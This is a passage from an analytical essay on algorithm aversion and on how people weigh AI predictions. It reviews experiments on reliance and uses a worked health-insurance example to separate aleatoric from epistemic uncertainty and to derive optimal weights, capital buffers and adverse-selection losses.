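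Antoniou counts any positive gap as algorithm aversion, even if it comes from a correct belief. If humans are 10 points better on average, someone with only a rough impression of the work should rate the algorithm's lower. So showing that aversion comes from beliefs doesn't show that it is a mistake, unless we also know that the beliefs are wrong.

To test the model, Antoniou recruited 349 people in the UK to judge whether answers to five economics questions were correct, with a 50p bonus for each correct judgment. Some participants saw questions with clear mathematical answers, while others saw questions that called for more judgment. Within each group, everyone saw the same answers, but some were told nothing about their source, some believed economists had written them and some believed chatbots had. If beliefs drove aversion, answers credited to economists should have had an advantage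 on the judgment questions and a smaller advantage, or none, on the mathematical ones. Dislike would have produced the same advantage on both.

Participants showed no measurable preference for the economists on either kind of question, so there was no aversion to explain. A belief that chatbots are better at economics could have cancelled out a dislike of them, though Antoniou reports no evidence of this. The experiment could also have missed a modest preference, because its equivalence test for the mathematical questions allowed a difference of up to 1.5 on a scale from −5 to +5. Participants were also checking somebody else's answers, which threatens their pride less than giving up their own.

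Other experiments suggest that people's beliefs about algorithms explain at least part of the aversion. Antoniou cites Germann and Merkle, whose participants cared about investment returns and had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as the manager. In a study by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, although they still used it too little.

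### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

Evidence about accuracy won't change the mind of a worker who already knows the algorithm is better but overrides it to protect her reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how overriding the algorithm can be rational. In the model, a worker predicts which of two outcomes will occur. She has her own view and an algorithm's prediction, which her manager can also see. Highly skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and less skilled workers are less accurate. The worker knows her own skill level but her manager doesn't, and she wants the manager to think she is highly skilled.

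The firm would do best if less skilled workers always followed the algorithm and highly skilled workers always used their own judgment. But then only highly skilled workers would ever override the algorithm, so a single override would prove that someone was highly skilled. Less skilled workers would immediately start overriding it too. Weitzner shows that there is one stable pattern in which forecasts still tell the manager something about skill. Highly skilled workers always report their own view, and less skilled workers who disagree with the algorithm follow it only some of the time. (Without an algorithm the problem disappears, because a worker can then look skilled only by being accurate, and has every reason to report what she really thinks.)

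In Weitzner's numerical example, less skilled workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and highly skilled workers 62%. With equal numbers of both types of worker, average accuracy would be 61% under the ideal arrangement. In the stable pattern, less skilled workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of disagreements, and average accuracy is 58.5%, so the firm would get better forecasts from the algorithm alone.

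Workers override the algorithm more as it becomes less certain, even when it is still better than they are. Weitzner gives two reasons. An override is less likely to end in an embarrassing error when the algorithm is less accurate. Highly skilled workers also disagree with a weaker algorithm more often, so overriding it is a stronger sign of skill. The first reason alone produces the result in Weitzner's equations, because the manager learns the outcome before judging the worker.

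In the first example, less skilled workers override almost every time, so suppose instead that they are right 55% of the time and highly skilled workers 90%. Solving Weitzner's equations for this case shows that less skilled workers follow an algorithm that is 80% accurate in about 54% of disagreements, and one that is 60% accurate in only about 12%. Yet overriding lowers the firm's accuracy less with the weaker algorithm, because that algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the less skilled workers are. They are right about 56% of the time with it, when always following it would have made them right 60% of the time. With the better algorithm, they are right about 69% of the time instead of 80%.

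Whether this counts as aversion depends on whose payoff matters. The less skilled worker knowingly rejects the better forecast, and her employer loses as a result. But she isn't acting against her own interests, so her choice would not count as aversion under the strict definition that Filiz and colleagues use. Training her to understand the algorithm wouldn't help, because she already understands it.

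Weitzner cites some evidence that fits the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation, and Shaffer and colleagues found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Weitzner acknowledges that the judges may simply have made mistakes. The model also leaves out legal liability and disciplinary rules, which could encourage people to follow the advice. For example, a nurse who wrongly overrules the software may have to justify the decision more than one who followed it.

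Hiding the algorithm's prediction from the manager would remove the incentive, because she could no longer tell who had overridden it. Weitzner doubts that this is practical, since the data scientists who maintain an algorithm will want to see its output. If the worker instead reports her own view and the manager makes the final forecast, the worker still has a reason to report a view that differs from the algorithm's.

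### When the algorithm seems to answer a different question

Some people turn down an AI's prediction because they fear it won't account for what makes them different from others, a worry psychologists call "uniqueness neglect". In *Robophobia*, a law-review article about bias against machines, Woods mentions it as one explanation for patients' resistance to medical AI. He finds a similar worry behind the complaint that algorithms can't do justice to individual defendants.

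The patient is right that her predicted risk is an average over people who may differ from her. But that is a reason to prefer a doctor's judgment only if the difference affects the outcome, the model has no input for it, and the doctor notices it and gives it about the right weight. Nurse A's disagreements with the ratings of grey-faced patients met all three conditions. Nurse B could have said "every patient is unique" about each rating she disputed, but she would still have done worse than the software.

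People can also reject an algorithm's advice because they have other goals. Woods points out that discrimination and speed matter in a bail decision, as well as the risk of reoffending. A judge might therefore accept that a defendant's risk score is accurate and still decide against what it suggests. Researchers can check for this by asking the judge to predict the same outcome as the algorithm. If her prediction matches the score but her decision doesn't, she isn't doubting the algorithm's accuracy, so counting how often she "overrode" it doesn't measure algorithm aversion.

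### Woods's argument against robophobia

Woods believes that good reasons like these account for little of the resistance to algorithms. He calls the rest "robophobia", a bias against nonhuman decision-makers, and argues that it mainly harms people.

Woods begins with the principle that we should compare an algorithm with whatever it would replace. A fatal crash doesn't show that self-driving cars are a bad idea, just as a child's fever after a measles vaccine doesn't show that the vaccine is, because we also have to ask what would happen without them. This principle is hard to dispute as far as results are concerned, and it also underlies appropriate reliance. But Irlenbusch's point about dignity and agency applies here, because some people hold that certain decisions belong to humans whatever the results. Woods openly rejects that view.

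His next premise is that algorithms already outperform people at many tasks. He cites research going back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical predictions of patients' behaviour were better than clinicians' intuitions. Some of his other evidence is weaker. Tesla reported one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous system on, while the US average was one crash every 492,000 miles. But Tesla's drivers choose when to switch the system on and are supposed to supervise it, so the figures don't compare a computer with a human on the same roads.

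Woods argues that people hold machines to standards they don't apply to each other. Critics demand explanations from algorithms, while human judges routinely issue orders without giving reasons. In one survey, judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human-operated car for the same conduct, and awarded the injured person higher damages.

Some of this extra strictness is reasonable, as Woods concedes. He notes that a flawed algorithm that makes millions of decisions can do more damage than one flawed person, and that a higher standard may make sense when we lack information about an algorithm's performance. That lack of information matters a great deal for uncertain predictions, because a nurse who reads "60% confidence" on a screen often doesn't know how accurate such figures have been in her hospital.

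Woods's argument depends mainly on the premise that people's reasons for resisting algorithms explain their behaviour but don't justify it. He considers fear of the unknown, lack of transparency, loss of control, worries about jobs, disgust, overconfidence in human ability and the hope that a human will come up with a near-perfect answer, which Dietvorst and Bharti studied in experiments. He replies to each. On transparency, for instance, he says human reasoning is often just as hard to inspect, and people are better at disguising it. His replies are more persuasive for people who receive a decision than for people whose work is at stake. Worry about jobs is a poor reason for a patient to reject a diagnosis, but a worker may be right that an algorithm threatens her position, even if, as Woods argues, mass unemployment is unlikely.

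Finally, Woods denies that preferring humans is just a matter of taste, because other people bear some of the consequences. His example is Alfred, who likes human doctors and takes his child to one, drives himself because he overrates his driving, and ignores the algorithm his bank provides for managing loans. His preferences leave his child, the people he drives past and the bank's shareholders worse off. Woods would let people choose for themselves when the consequences fall mainly on them, for example in picking a surgeon.

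He concludes that society should accept much more risk from algorithms, and should consider making them the default for some jobs unless someone can make a good case for a human. He would even allow self-driving cars that were 20% worse than human drivers if he expected the cars to improve quickly. That goes further than his comparative principle supports on its own. The people injured in the meantime may not be the ones who benefit later, and the accuracy that software might reach next year doesn't give a nurse a reason to rely on it for today's patient.

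Woods also gives three general reasons for caution: algorithms may harm disadvantaged groups more than others, they may give too much power to the companies that own them, and people sometimes trust machines too much. He considers none of these enough to justify the general hostility he describes. But a person deciding whether to follow a particular prediction still has the hard task of finding out whether the algorithm is better in that case.

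### A banker's involvement makes AI advice more persuasive

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large German savings bank that gives some idea of how much accuracy people can lose by discounting an AI's advice. The researchers trained a model to predict which personal loans would default, and it was right 73% of the time in tests. They then asked 27 of the bank's advisers to assess loans drawn from a set of 24, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. The advisers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. On average, their recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

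In the autumn of 2021, customers visiting two bank branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then received advice and decided again. One group received the AI's own advice, another received advice that a banker had produced with the AI, and a third received that same joint advice with no mention of the AI. At least 10% of participants would have one of their decisions paid out. Both the AI's recommendations and the joint ones were right for seven of the ten loans.

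For the four loans on which the two sets of advice were identical, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79% of the time when it came from a banker and an AI, and 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions, Yang and colleagues estimate the gap at 15.5 percentage points. It was about 21 points for the riskier loans and about nine for the safer ones, though the smaller gap isn't clearly different from zero. The analysis covers 130 customers in the three groups, so these estimates are fairly rough.

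Customers who were told only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who were told about both, so they apparently weren't reasoning that a human and an AI would catch each other's mistakes. In a follow-up online experiment by Yang and colleagues, everyone received identical advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. People again followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, which the researchers attribute to greater emotional trust in the adviser rather than a belief that the advice was better.

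Following the advice more closely increased customers' payoffs. The researchers estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher with the joint advice than with the AI's alone, with nearly all of the difference coming from the riskier loans. This figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of payoffs, which gives heavy weight to avoiding very large losses, so it doesn't mean that the average customer earned 45% more euros.

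These customers discounted advice because of its source, though they weren't averse in the strict sense, since nobody had told them that the AI was better than they were. The online experiment suggests that they would have discounted it even if they had known that the source made no difference to its accuracy. That is closer to dislike in Antoniou's sense than to a mistaken belief. Adding a banker offset the discounting but took up the banker's time. A reassuring human could also make bad advice more persuasive, and Yang and colleagues warn against applying their results where the AI is unreliable.

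### Wanting more evidence before answering

People can also treat an AI's advice warily without rejecting it, by taking longer to decide. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, measured this in two online experiments, each with 46 participants who were not recruited as clinicians. Participants saw X-rays with advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human, such as "AI: Fractured", and had to agree or disagree quickly. The human advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second.

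Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI than to other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than to the radiologists. To find out why, van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which a person collects evidence for agreeing and for disagreeing until one total reaches a threshold. A slow answer can mean evidence is building up slowly, or that the person wants more of it before answering. Evidence built up equally fast for human and AI advisers, but the threshold tended to be higher for the AI. In the first experiment, participants needed about 11% more evidence to agree with correct advice when they thought it came from an AI.

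A higher threshold could reflect either caution or bias. If participants had simply been biased against the AI, they should have needed more evidence than usual to accept its advice, but no more than usual to reject it. In the first experiment they seem to have needed more for both, which looks like caution. The second experiment is less clear. When the advice was correct, the model's estimated probability that the threshold was higher with the AI than with radiologists was 82% for agreeing but only 31% for disagreeing.

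Caution is useful only if it improves decisions. In the first experiment, participants agreed with the AI about as often as with other people, so the extra time made no measurable difference to what they accepted. In the second, when the advice correctly said that an X-ray showed no fracture, they agreed with radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88% of the time. Doubting the AI more made them miss some correct answers. But they had no reason to think it was as good as a trained radiologist, so they weren't turning down an adviser they knew to be better.

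Van Maanen and colleagues stress that the effects were small. Participants' general tendency to agree with any advice was 5 to 30 times as large. But the researchers add that even a slight shift could matter over the huge number of medical decisions. To find out whether such a shift was a bias, one would have to show people that the AI was as accurate as the radiologists and see whether the threshold came down.

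## Insurance pricing and the two kinds of uncertainty

An underwriter who sees a wide range around a predicted cost can't tell from its width why the prediction is uncertain. The customer's health may be hard for anyone to predict (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may have learned too little about similar customers (epistemic uncertainty). The underwriter has to set a price either way. Epistemic uncertainty makes her own estimate more useful by comparison, but aleatoric uncertainty usually doesn't, because it affects her estimate just as much.

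### One customer's yearly cost

Suppose the model's inputs are age, smoking and past diagnoses, and the customer is a 45-year-old non-smoker with mild asthma. Of the thousands of other people with the same inputs, most will need a few prescriptions in the coming year, while some will break a leg or develop cancer. A model could predict their average cost exactly and still be far off for this customer. The variation in outcomes that the model's inputs can't explain, however many examples it has, is called aleatoric uncertainty.

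Now suppose that only 12 people in the model's training data had asthma, and that two of them happened to have an expensive year. The model's estimate of the average cost could then be off by hundreds of dollars. This is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can easily look up the word.

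The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. If the insurer adds a lung-function test, it explains some of the previously unexplained variation among people with asthma. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding an input generally reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn from the same number of examples. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. Calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" therefore means only that it can't be reduced with the present inputs. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error of a model that is too simple for its task. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that this error can count as either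 kind, depending on the definition.

More data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a simple construction. All the training examples come from one group, whose outcomes are fair coin flips. In a second group, every outcome equals the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. No number of examples from the first group reveals that value, but a single example from the second does. An insurer that has only covered people under 65 is in a similar position when an 80-year-old applies, because data on a million more customers under 65 may do little to improve its estimate of her risk.

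Young also casts doubt on a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. In some conditions the models converge on the same answer even though the true uncertainty hasn't changed, and in others their disagreement mostly reflects the random settings they started training from. A low figure for "knowledge uncertainty" therefore gives an underwriter weak evidence that the model has seen enough customers like the one being priced.

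### The best weight on the prediction

To work out how much weight the underwriter should give the model, let μ be the average yearly cost of customers like this one. This customer's actual cost will be μ + e, where e is the effect of luck over the year. The model predicts μ + a and the underwriter's first estimate is μ + h, so a and h are their errors in estimating μ. Assume that e, a and h are independent and average out to zero over many customers, and call their variances (their average squares) N, A and H.

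If she gives the model a weight of w, her final estimate misses the customer's actual cost by

w × a + (1 − w) × h − e

Since the errors are independent, the average squared miss is

w²A + (1 − w)²H + N

The last term is the same whatever weight she chooses. To minimise the other two, set the derivative with respect to w to zero, which gives wA = (1 − w)H and therefore

best weight = H / (A + H)

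The customer's luck doesn't affect which estimate of her cost the underwriter should prefer, because it makes every estimate worse by the same amount.

Suppose the model's own error has a standard deviation of $400 and the underwriter's $800. The best weight on the model's prediction is then 640,000 / (160,000 + 640,000) = 0.8. If luck has a standard deviation of $2,000, the model's 95% range extends about $4,000 either side of its prediction, which matches the $2,000 to $10,000 on the underwriter's screen. If the standard deviation of luck doubled, the range would be almost twice as wide, but the best weight would still be 0.8. If the model's own error rose to $800 instead, the range would widen by only about $220 on each side, but the best weight would fall to 0.5.

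The width of the range is therefore a very poor guide to how much she should rely on the model, because it mostly reflects luck. The kind of uncertainty that matters for that decision barely affects the width.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention an argument, popular among Bayesian statisticians, that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant when someone has to decide immediately. That is reasonable when there is only one prediction to act on. But an underwriter who also has her own estimate has to choose between the two, so the source matters even if she can't wait for more information.

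Luck makes it harder for the underwriter to find out that the model is better. If she could observe μ directly, about 15 customers would be enough to distinguish the model's advantage from chance (at two standard errors, assuming bell-shaped errors). But she sees only what each customer actually cost, so she needs about 240. If luck were twice as variable, she would need about 900. Real health costs include rare, enormous bills, so she would need even more in practice. She may therefore be wrong to ignore the model even if she has never noticed it doing better.

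### Errors that the underwriter and the model share

The underwriter may have learned her trade from the same old claims that the model was trained on, in which case both will underestimate the cost of a new drug. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) sets out the general rule, in which the error of a combined estimate depends on how large each estimator's errors are and on how far they share them. If S is the covariance between the model's error and the underwriter's, the rule gives

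best weight = (H − S) / (A + H − 2S)

With the same $400 and $800 errors, a correlation of 0.25 raises the best weight on the model from 0.8 to about 0.88. At a correlation of 0.5 the weight reaches 1, and the underwriter's estimate no longer improves the result. Above that, the weight exceeds 1, which puts the combined estimate beyond the model's prediction, on the side away from her own. Weights above 1 can cancel shared errors, but the paper warns that they can be unstable.

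Luck is an error that the two estimates share completely. Overlooking this can lead to a mistake that looks like careful calibration. Suppose an underwriter checks past files and finds that the model's estimates typically missed customers' actual costs by $2,040 and her own by $2,154. Using those figures in the simple formula gives a weight of 0.53. The correct weight is still 0.8, because most of both misses came from the same bad luck, which she has treated as two separate errors. She could get the right weight from her records if she also calculated the correlation between the two sets of misses.

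The underwriter may not set the final price, either. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of organisations in which people and AI agents work together, considers a firm that shows a person the AI's answer and then averages the person's answer equally with it. For the errors in this example, an underwriter in such a firm should move 60% of the way to the model's prediction before submitting her figure, because the firm's averaging raises the total weight on the model to 80%. If she moved 80% of the way, the total would be 90%. A weight of advice that looks too low for her may therefore be right for the firm.

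### Causes that only the underwriter can see

Aleatoric uncertainty can be a good reason to rely less on the model if the person has information that explains some of the variation the model can't predict. Suppose a customer mentions on the phone that she has been waiting months for a hip operation, which the model has no input for. Across all customers, differences of this kind explain variation in cost with a standard deviation of $600, and the underwriter takes them into account.

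The model's error now includes everything it misses about these causes, so its variance rises from 160,000 to 160,000 + 360,000 = 520,000. The underwriter's error is still $800. The best weight on the model is

640,000 / (520,000 + 640,000) ≈ 0.55

An accurate display would attribute the extra $600 to randomness in the data, because the model can't explain it with its current inputs. An underwriter who sees "data randomness" would then be right to rely less on the model, provided she can see the cause herself. If neither she nor the model can see it, it adds to the error they share, and the best weight returns to 0.8.

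The underwriter can't use the display to tell these situations apart. Adding the hidden causes widens the model's range from about ±$4,000 to ±$4,170, whether or not she can see them. She has to ask herself what she knows about this customer that isn't in the model.

Even with this exception, she would have to see causes worth about $1,550 to justify a weight as low as 0.2, like that of the underwriter who stayed close to her own figure at the start. Correcting the model's prediction is also a better use of what she has learned than giving it less weight. If she knows that the hip operation will add $3,000, she can add that to the prediction and give the corrected figure a weight of 0.8. The typical error about the customer's expected cost is then about $358, compared with about $536 if she gives the uncorrected prediction a weight of 0.55. This only works if she can put a reasonably accurate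 price on the cause, which is harder when she has only a vague feeling that the customer sounded unwell.

An insurer can check whether its underwriters have such information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes grouping cases that an algorithm can't tell apart and testing whether the expert's predictions still vary with the outcomes within each group. In groups where they don't, the method gives the expert's predictions no weight. The paper's example of useful private information is a physician's free-form notes, which may contain details missing from the tables in an electronic health record.

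In the insurance example, the check would compare customers with identical inputs, for whom the model predicts the same cost. If the underwriter sees the hidden causes, customers she prices $1,000 higher will cost $360 more on average. If her adjustments are guesswork, those customers will cost no more on average than the others. Luck makes this difference harder to see in a small sample but doesn't change the underlying average.

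### Experiments on the two kinds

People with no private information should rely less on a prediction because of epistemic uncertainty, meaning limits in the model's knowledge, but not because of pure randomness in outcomes. Asrzad and colleagues found something close to the reverse in their insurance-cost experiment. Both kinds of uncertainty reduced reliance compared with a prediction shown on its own, but randomness in the data reduced it more.

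Their two abstracts differ in the results they report as well as in their use of "trust" and "reliance". In 2025, Asrzad and colleagues also reported that low uncertainty raised trust above the level for predictions shown alone, a result that doesn't appear in the 2026 abstract. That result helps show whether people at least distinguish between cases, relying more on predictions with little uncertainty and less on those with a lot, or rely less whenever uncertainty is mentioned, which would be closer to a blanket reduction. The 2025 abstract also listed a modest gain in perceived trust, whereas the 2026 abstract lists gains only in satisfaction and perceived usefulness.

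Neither abstract gives the size of the effects or reports whether the participants' cost predictions became more or less accurate. The experiment therefore can't show whether the larger response to data randomness was a mistake. That response would have been justified if participants had information about the customers that the model lacked, but people recruited for an experiment seldom know more about a customer than the researchers tell them.

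Another pair of experiments found no reliable difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, asked people in the United States to estimate house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical household income in the area. They used the judge–advisor set-up, with a range around the AI's price. Each experiment had 80 participants, all of whom had passed a test on what the two kinds of uncertainty meant, under the plainer names "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty".

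In the first experiment, half the participants read that the range around the AI's price came from data uncertainty, and the other half read that it came from knowledge uncertainty. The narrowest range extended 3% on either side of the price and the widest extended 90%. Holstein and colleagues estimated a weight of advice of 0.876 when uncertainty is zero and the participant's first estimate lies outside the range. Going from the narrowest range to the widest lowered the weight by about 0.29 (the coefficient for uncertainty was −0.338). The label itself made almost no difference (coefficient −0.003). The weight fell more steeply with uncertainty for participants who read that the range came from knowledge uncertainty, but this difference was not statistically significant (coefficient −0.170, p = 0.08).

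The non-significant result doesn't show that the two kinds of uncertainty had the same effect. The 95% confidence interval for that extra decline runs from about −0.36 to 0.02, so it is compatible with a large additional drop for knowledge uncertainty but only a tiny one for data uncertainty. If anything, these participants leaned the opposite way from those of Asrzad and colleagues.

In the second experiment, some participants saw only a range, while others also saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight was 0.475 with the range alone and 0.446 with the separate ratings, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants who saw the ratings relied less on the predictions as either kind of uncertainty rose.

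| Rating, compared with "very low" | Change in weight for data uncertainty | Change in weight for knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.134 | −0.033 |
| High | −0.217 | −0.179 |
| Very high | −0.267 | −0.244 |

Data uncertainty has the larger coefficient at every level here, as in the insurance experiment, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The comparison is also uneven because Holstein and colleagues set the ratings by ranking each kind separately, so "high" data uncertainty and "high" knowledge uncertainty may not have widened the range by the same amount. When both ratings were "very high", the median weight was zero, so participants ignored the advice in at least half of the responses. Participants also rejected advice outright more often when they saw high ratings than when they saw an equally uncertain range without ratings, although this result was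 borderline for knowledge uncertainty.

Participants in the first experiment were probably right to treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike, though for a reason they couldn't have known. Holstein and colleagues simulated the AI's advice by moving the middle of each range away from the true price by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty, whatever the label. At 60% uncertainty, the AI's price was off by 45%. Higher "data uncertainty" therefore meant less accurate advice, just as higher "knowledge uncertainty" did, rather than bad luck that would spoil everyone's estimate equally. In both cases the advice deserved less weight. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine whether participants' reliance was appropriate or improved their estimates.

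Wide ranges also reduced reliance for a reason that had little to do with either kind of uncertainty. Participants whose first estimate lay inside the AI's range moved much less towards its midpoint. In the first experiment, the fitted weight for them was about 0.3 at almost any level of uncertainty. A wider range is more likely to contain a person's first estimate, so more people feel that their estimate has been confirmed. The underwriter who starts at $4,000 and sees a range from $2,000 to $10,000 may take it as support for her estimate. But the model's best single figure is still $6,000, and if that figure should get a weight of 0.8, she should move to $5,600.

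People do seem to care about the distinction when they can do more than accept or reject a number. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey on AI systems that prescribe medicines, described an aleatoric and an epistemic scenario to clinicians without using those terms. About 60% said the two called for fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case. In the aleatoric scenario, 71% wanted the AI to summarise the competing options and 15% wanted it to abstain. In the epistemic scenario, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted it to abstain.

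These are only stated preferences, but they make sense. An AI trained on too few similar patients may have no useful options to offer, whereas an AI with enough data can still estimate the odds when outcomes are unpredictable. An insurer could likewise send unusual applicants to a specialist and let the model price policies for ordinary customers whose costs vary a lot.

### The hope of a perfect forecast

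Dietvorst and Bharti proposed an explanation in 2020 for why randomness would put people off a good prediction. They argue that people have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error", so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. People who feel this way will prefer whichever method seems most likely to be nearly perfect, even if its average error is larger. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes nine studies in which Dietvorst and Bharti tested this idea.

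An example shows how this turns people against algorithms in unpredictable fields. Suppose an underwriter's dissatisfaction with an error is the square root of its size in dollars, so a $100 miss feels like 10 and a $900 miss like 30. In a predictable field, the model always misses by $100, while she is exactly right half the time and misses by $900 the other half. Her dissatisfaction averages 10 with the model and 15 with her own estimates, so she uses the model. In an unpredictable field, the model always misses by $1,600, while she misses by $100 half the time and by $3,600 the other half. Her dissatisfaction now averages 40 with the model and 35 with her own estimates, so she prefers her own, even though they miss by $1,850 on average and the model misses by $1,600.

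Dietvorst and Bharti had participants choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's in tasks with different amounts of randomness. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. As randomness increased, the algorithm became less likely to make a perfect forecast, as any forecaster would. Participants also became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. This comes close to algorithm aversion in the strict sense, and it can't be justified by private information because nobody could have beaten the algorithm's strategy.

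In another experiment, participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance. Expected earnings were the same with each model, which suggests that participants valued perfection for its own sake.

The preference isn't universal. Stock prices are about as unpredictable as anything people forecast, yet Hanaki and colleagues found that people forecasting them paid the most for algorithmic advice. But they were choosing among advisers, not deciding whether to give up their own forecasts. Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that better technology alone won't persuade people to use algorithms in inherently uncertain fields, because even the best possible algorithm will rarely be nearly perfect there.

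An insurer can be ruined by setting prices from predictions that are exactly right for most customers. Suppose that 90% of customers will cost $2,000 each and 10% will cost $42,000, and that nobody can tell in advance which customers will cost more. The average cost is $6,000. A model that predicts $6,000 for everyone is never close to any customer's actual cost. An underwriter who predicts $2,000 for everyone is exactly right for 90% of them, but if the insurer charges that amount, it loses an average of $4,000 per customer. After reviewing her files, she might sincerely believe that she is a better forecaster than the model.

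### Margins and capital

Outcome noise should affect the safety margin an insurer adds to its prices and the capital it holds in reserve. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 customers, and luck makes each customer's cost vary with a standard deviation of $2,000. If these variations are independent, they largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total is $2,000 × √10,000 = $200,000, or $20 per customer. To be 99.5% sure of covering the claims, the insurer needs about 2.58 standard deviations more than the expected total, which is about $515,000, or $52 per customer. It can collect this money through higher premiums, hold it as capital, or do both.

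If luck were twice as variable, the insurer would need about $103 per customer, and its best estimate of each customer's cost would be exactly the same. With only 100 customers, it would need about $515 per customer even at the original level of luck, because there would be fewer people to share it. For the group in which one customer in ten costs $42,000, the standard deviation is $12,000 and the buffer for 10,000 customers is about $309 each. (The 2.58 assumes a bell-shaped total, which is reasonable for 10,000 customers but too optimistic for 100 with rare, very large claims.)

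An underwriter who responds to a model's wide range by relying less on the model moves the price towards her own estimate. If she starts at $4,000, the model predicts $6,000 and the best weight on the model is 0.8, the best estimate is $5,600. With a weight of 0.2, she would settle on $4,400, responding to the risk of an expensive year by pricing $1,200 below the best estimate. If her first estimate had been above the model's, the same habit would have raised the price. She may think she is being careful, but relying less on the model doesn't provide a safety margin.

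Errors in the estimates themselves call for capital too, especially when the same error affects many customers. If the insurer's estimates are $400 too low for all 10,000 customers, it will lose $4 million, nearly eight times the buffer for luck. Adding customers makes this loss bigger instead of averaging it out. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore justify both giving the model less weight and holding more capital. (Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, may lead an insurer to charge still more.)

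The Actuaries Institute's *Into the Fog*, a summary of a 2025 conference session on neural networks in insurance, recommends a similar division of labour. Insurers can use models that predict a full distribution of losses, not just an average, when calculating capital and reinsurance, the cover they buy for themselves. Where a model has learned too little, which may be the case for new threats in cyber insurance, the insurer should flag this and respond with expert review, stress tests or more conservative assumptions. It might also exclude some risks from the policy. Most of these measures deal with the uncertainty without assuming that an underwriter's unaided guess would be better.

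### Why underpriced customers arrive first

Unlike luck, errors in estimating expected costs also affect which customers an insurer keeps. Customers can compare prices, and those it overcharges will tend to go elsewhere, so the overcharges may not offset the undercharges.

In an extreme case, every customer can buy cover from a rival at exactly her expected cost and always takes the cheaper offer. The insurer then attracts only the customers it has underpriced, and its average loss per customer is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of its pricing error. If the model's error is $400 and the underwriter's is $800, the loss depends on how much weight the insurer gives the model.

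| Weight on the model | Typical error about expected cost | Average loss on each customer attracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 | $638 |
| 0.2 | $645 | $515 |
| 0.5 | $447 | $357 |
| 0.8 | $358 | $285 |
| 1 | $400 | $319 |

An underwriter who cuts the weight on the AI's prediction from 0.8 to 0.2 because its range looks wide would increase the loss per customer by $230. Actual losses would be smaller because real customers compare prices less thoroughly than this example assumes and rivals also make errors. The ranking of the weights would be the same.

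The customer's luck doesn't appear in the table because neither she nor the rival can foresee it. If she is going to break a leg in March, that doesn't affect which insurer she chooses in January.

A general safety margin doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the insurer gives the model the best weight and then raises every price by $300. The customers it had underpriced by less than $300 now leave, and the share of customers who choose it falls from half to about a fifth. It had underpriced the remaining customers the most, and it still loses about $200 on each of them.

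Even without a well-informed rival, an insurer is at a disadvantage if customers know more about their own health than it does. KeAi's *Big data and LASSO improve health insurance risk prediction* (2026), which describes a study of critical-illness insurance in China, notes that applicants often do know more, and that this can lead to adverse selection, in which a policy attracts the people who are most expensive to cover. The study examined whether additional data sources could improve insurers' risk assessments and which were most worth collecting.

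The customer waiting for a hip operation knows about it, even if the model's display attributes its cost to randomness. In the extreme case above, if only customers know about such causes, the average loss at a weight of 0.8 rises from $285 to about $557. If the underwriter takes the causes into account in her own estimate and lowers the model's weight to 0.55, the loss is about $427. If she can add their exact cost to the model's prediction before giving it a weight of 0.8, the loss returns to $285. The insurer can therefore reduce its losses by asking applicants whether they are waiting for an operation and including the answer in the model's inputs.

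## Whether high stakes alone justify relying less

The underwriter's best weight on her model depended only on how accurate the two estimates were, so it would be the same for a $600 premium as for a $60,000 one. Many people feel that the stakes should matter, and that an AI they would trust to pick a recipe shouldn't read brain scans.

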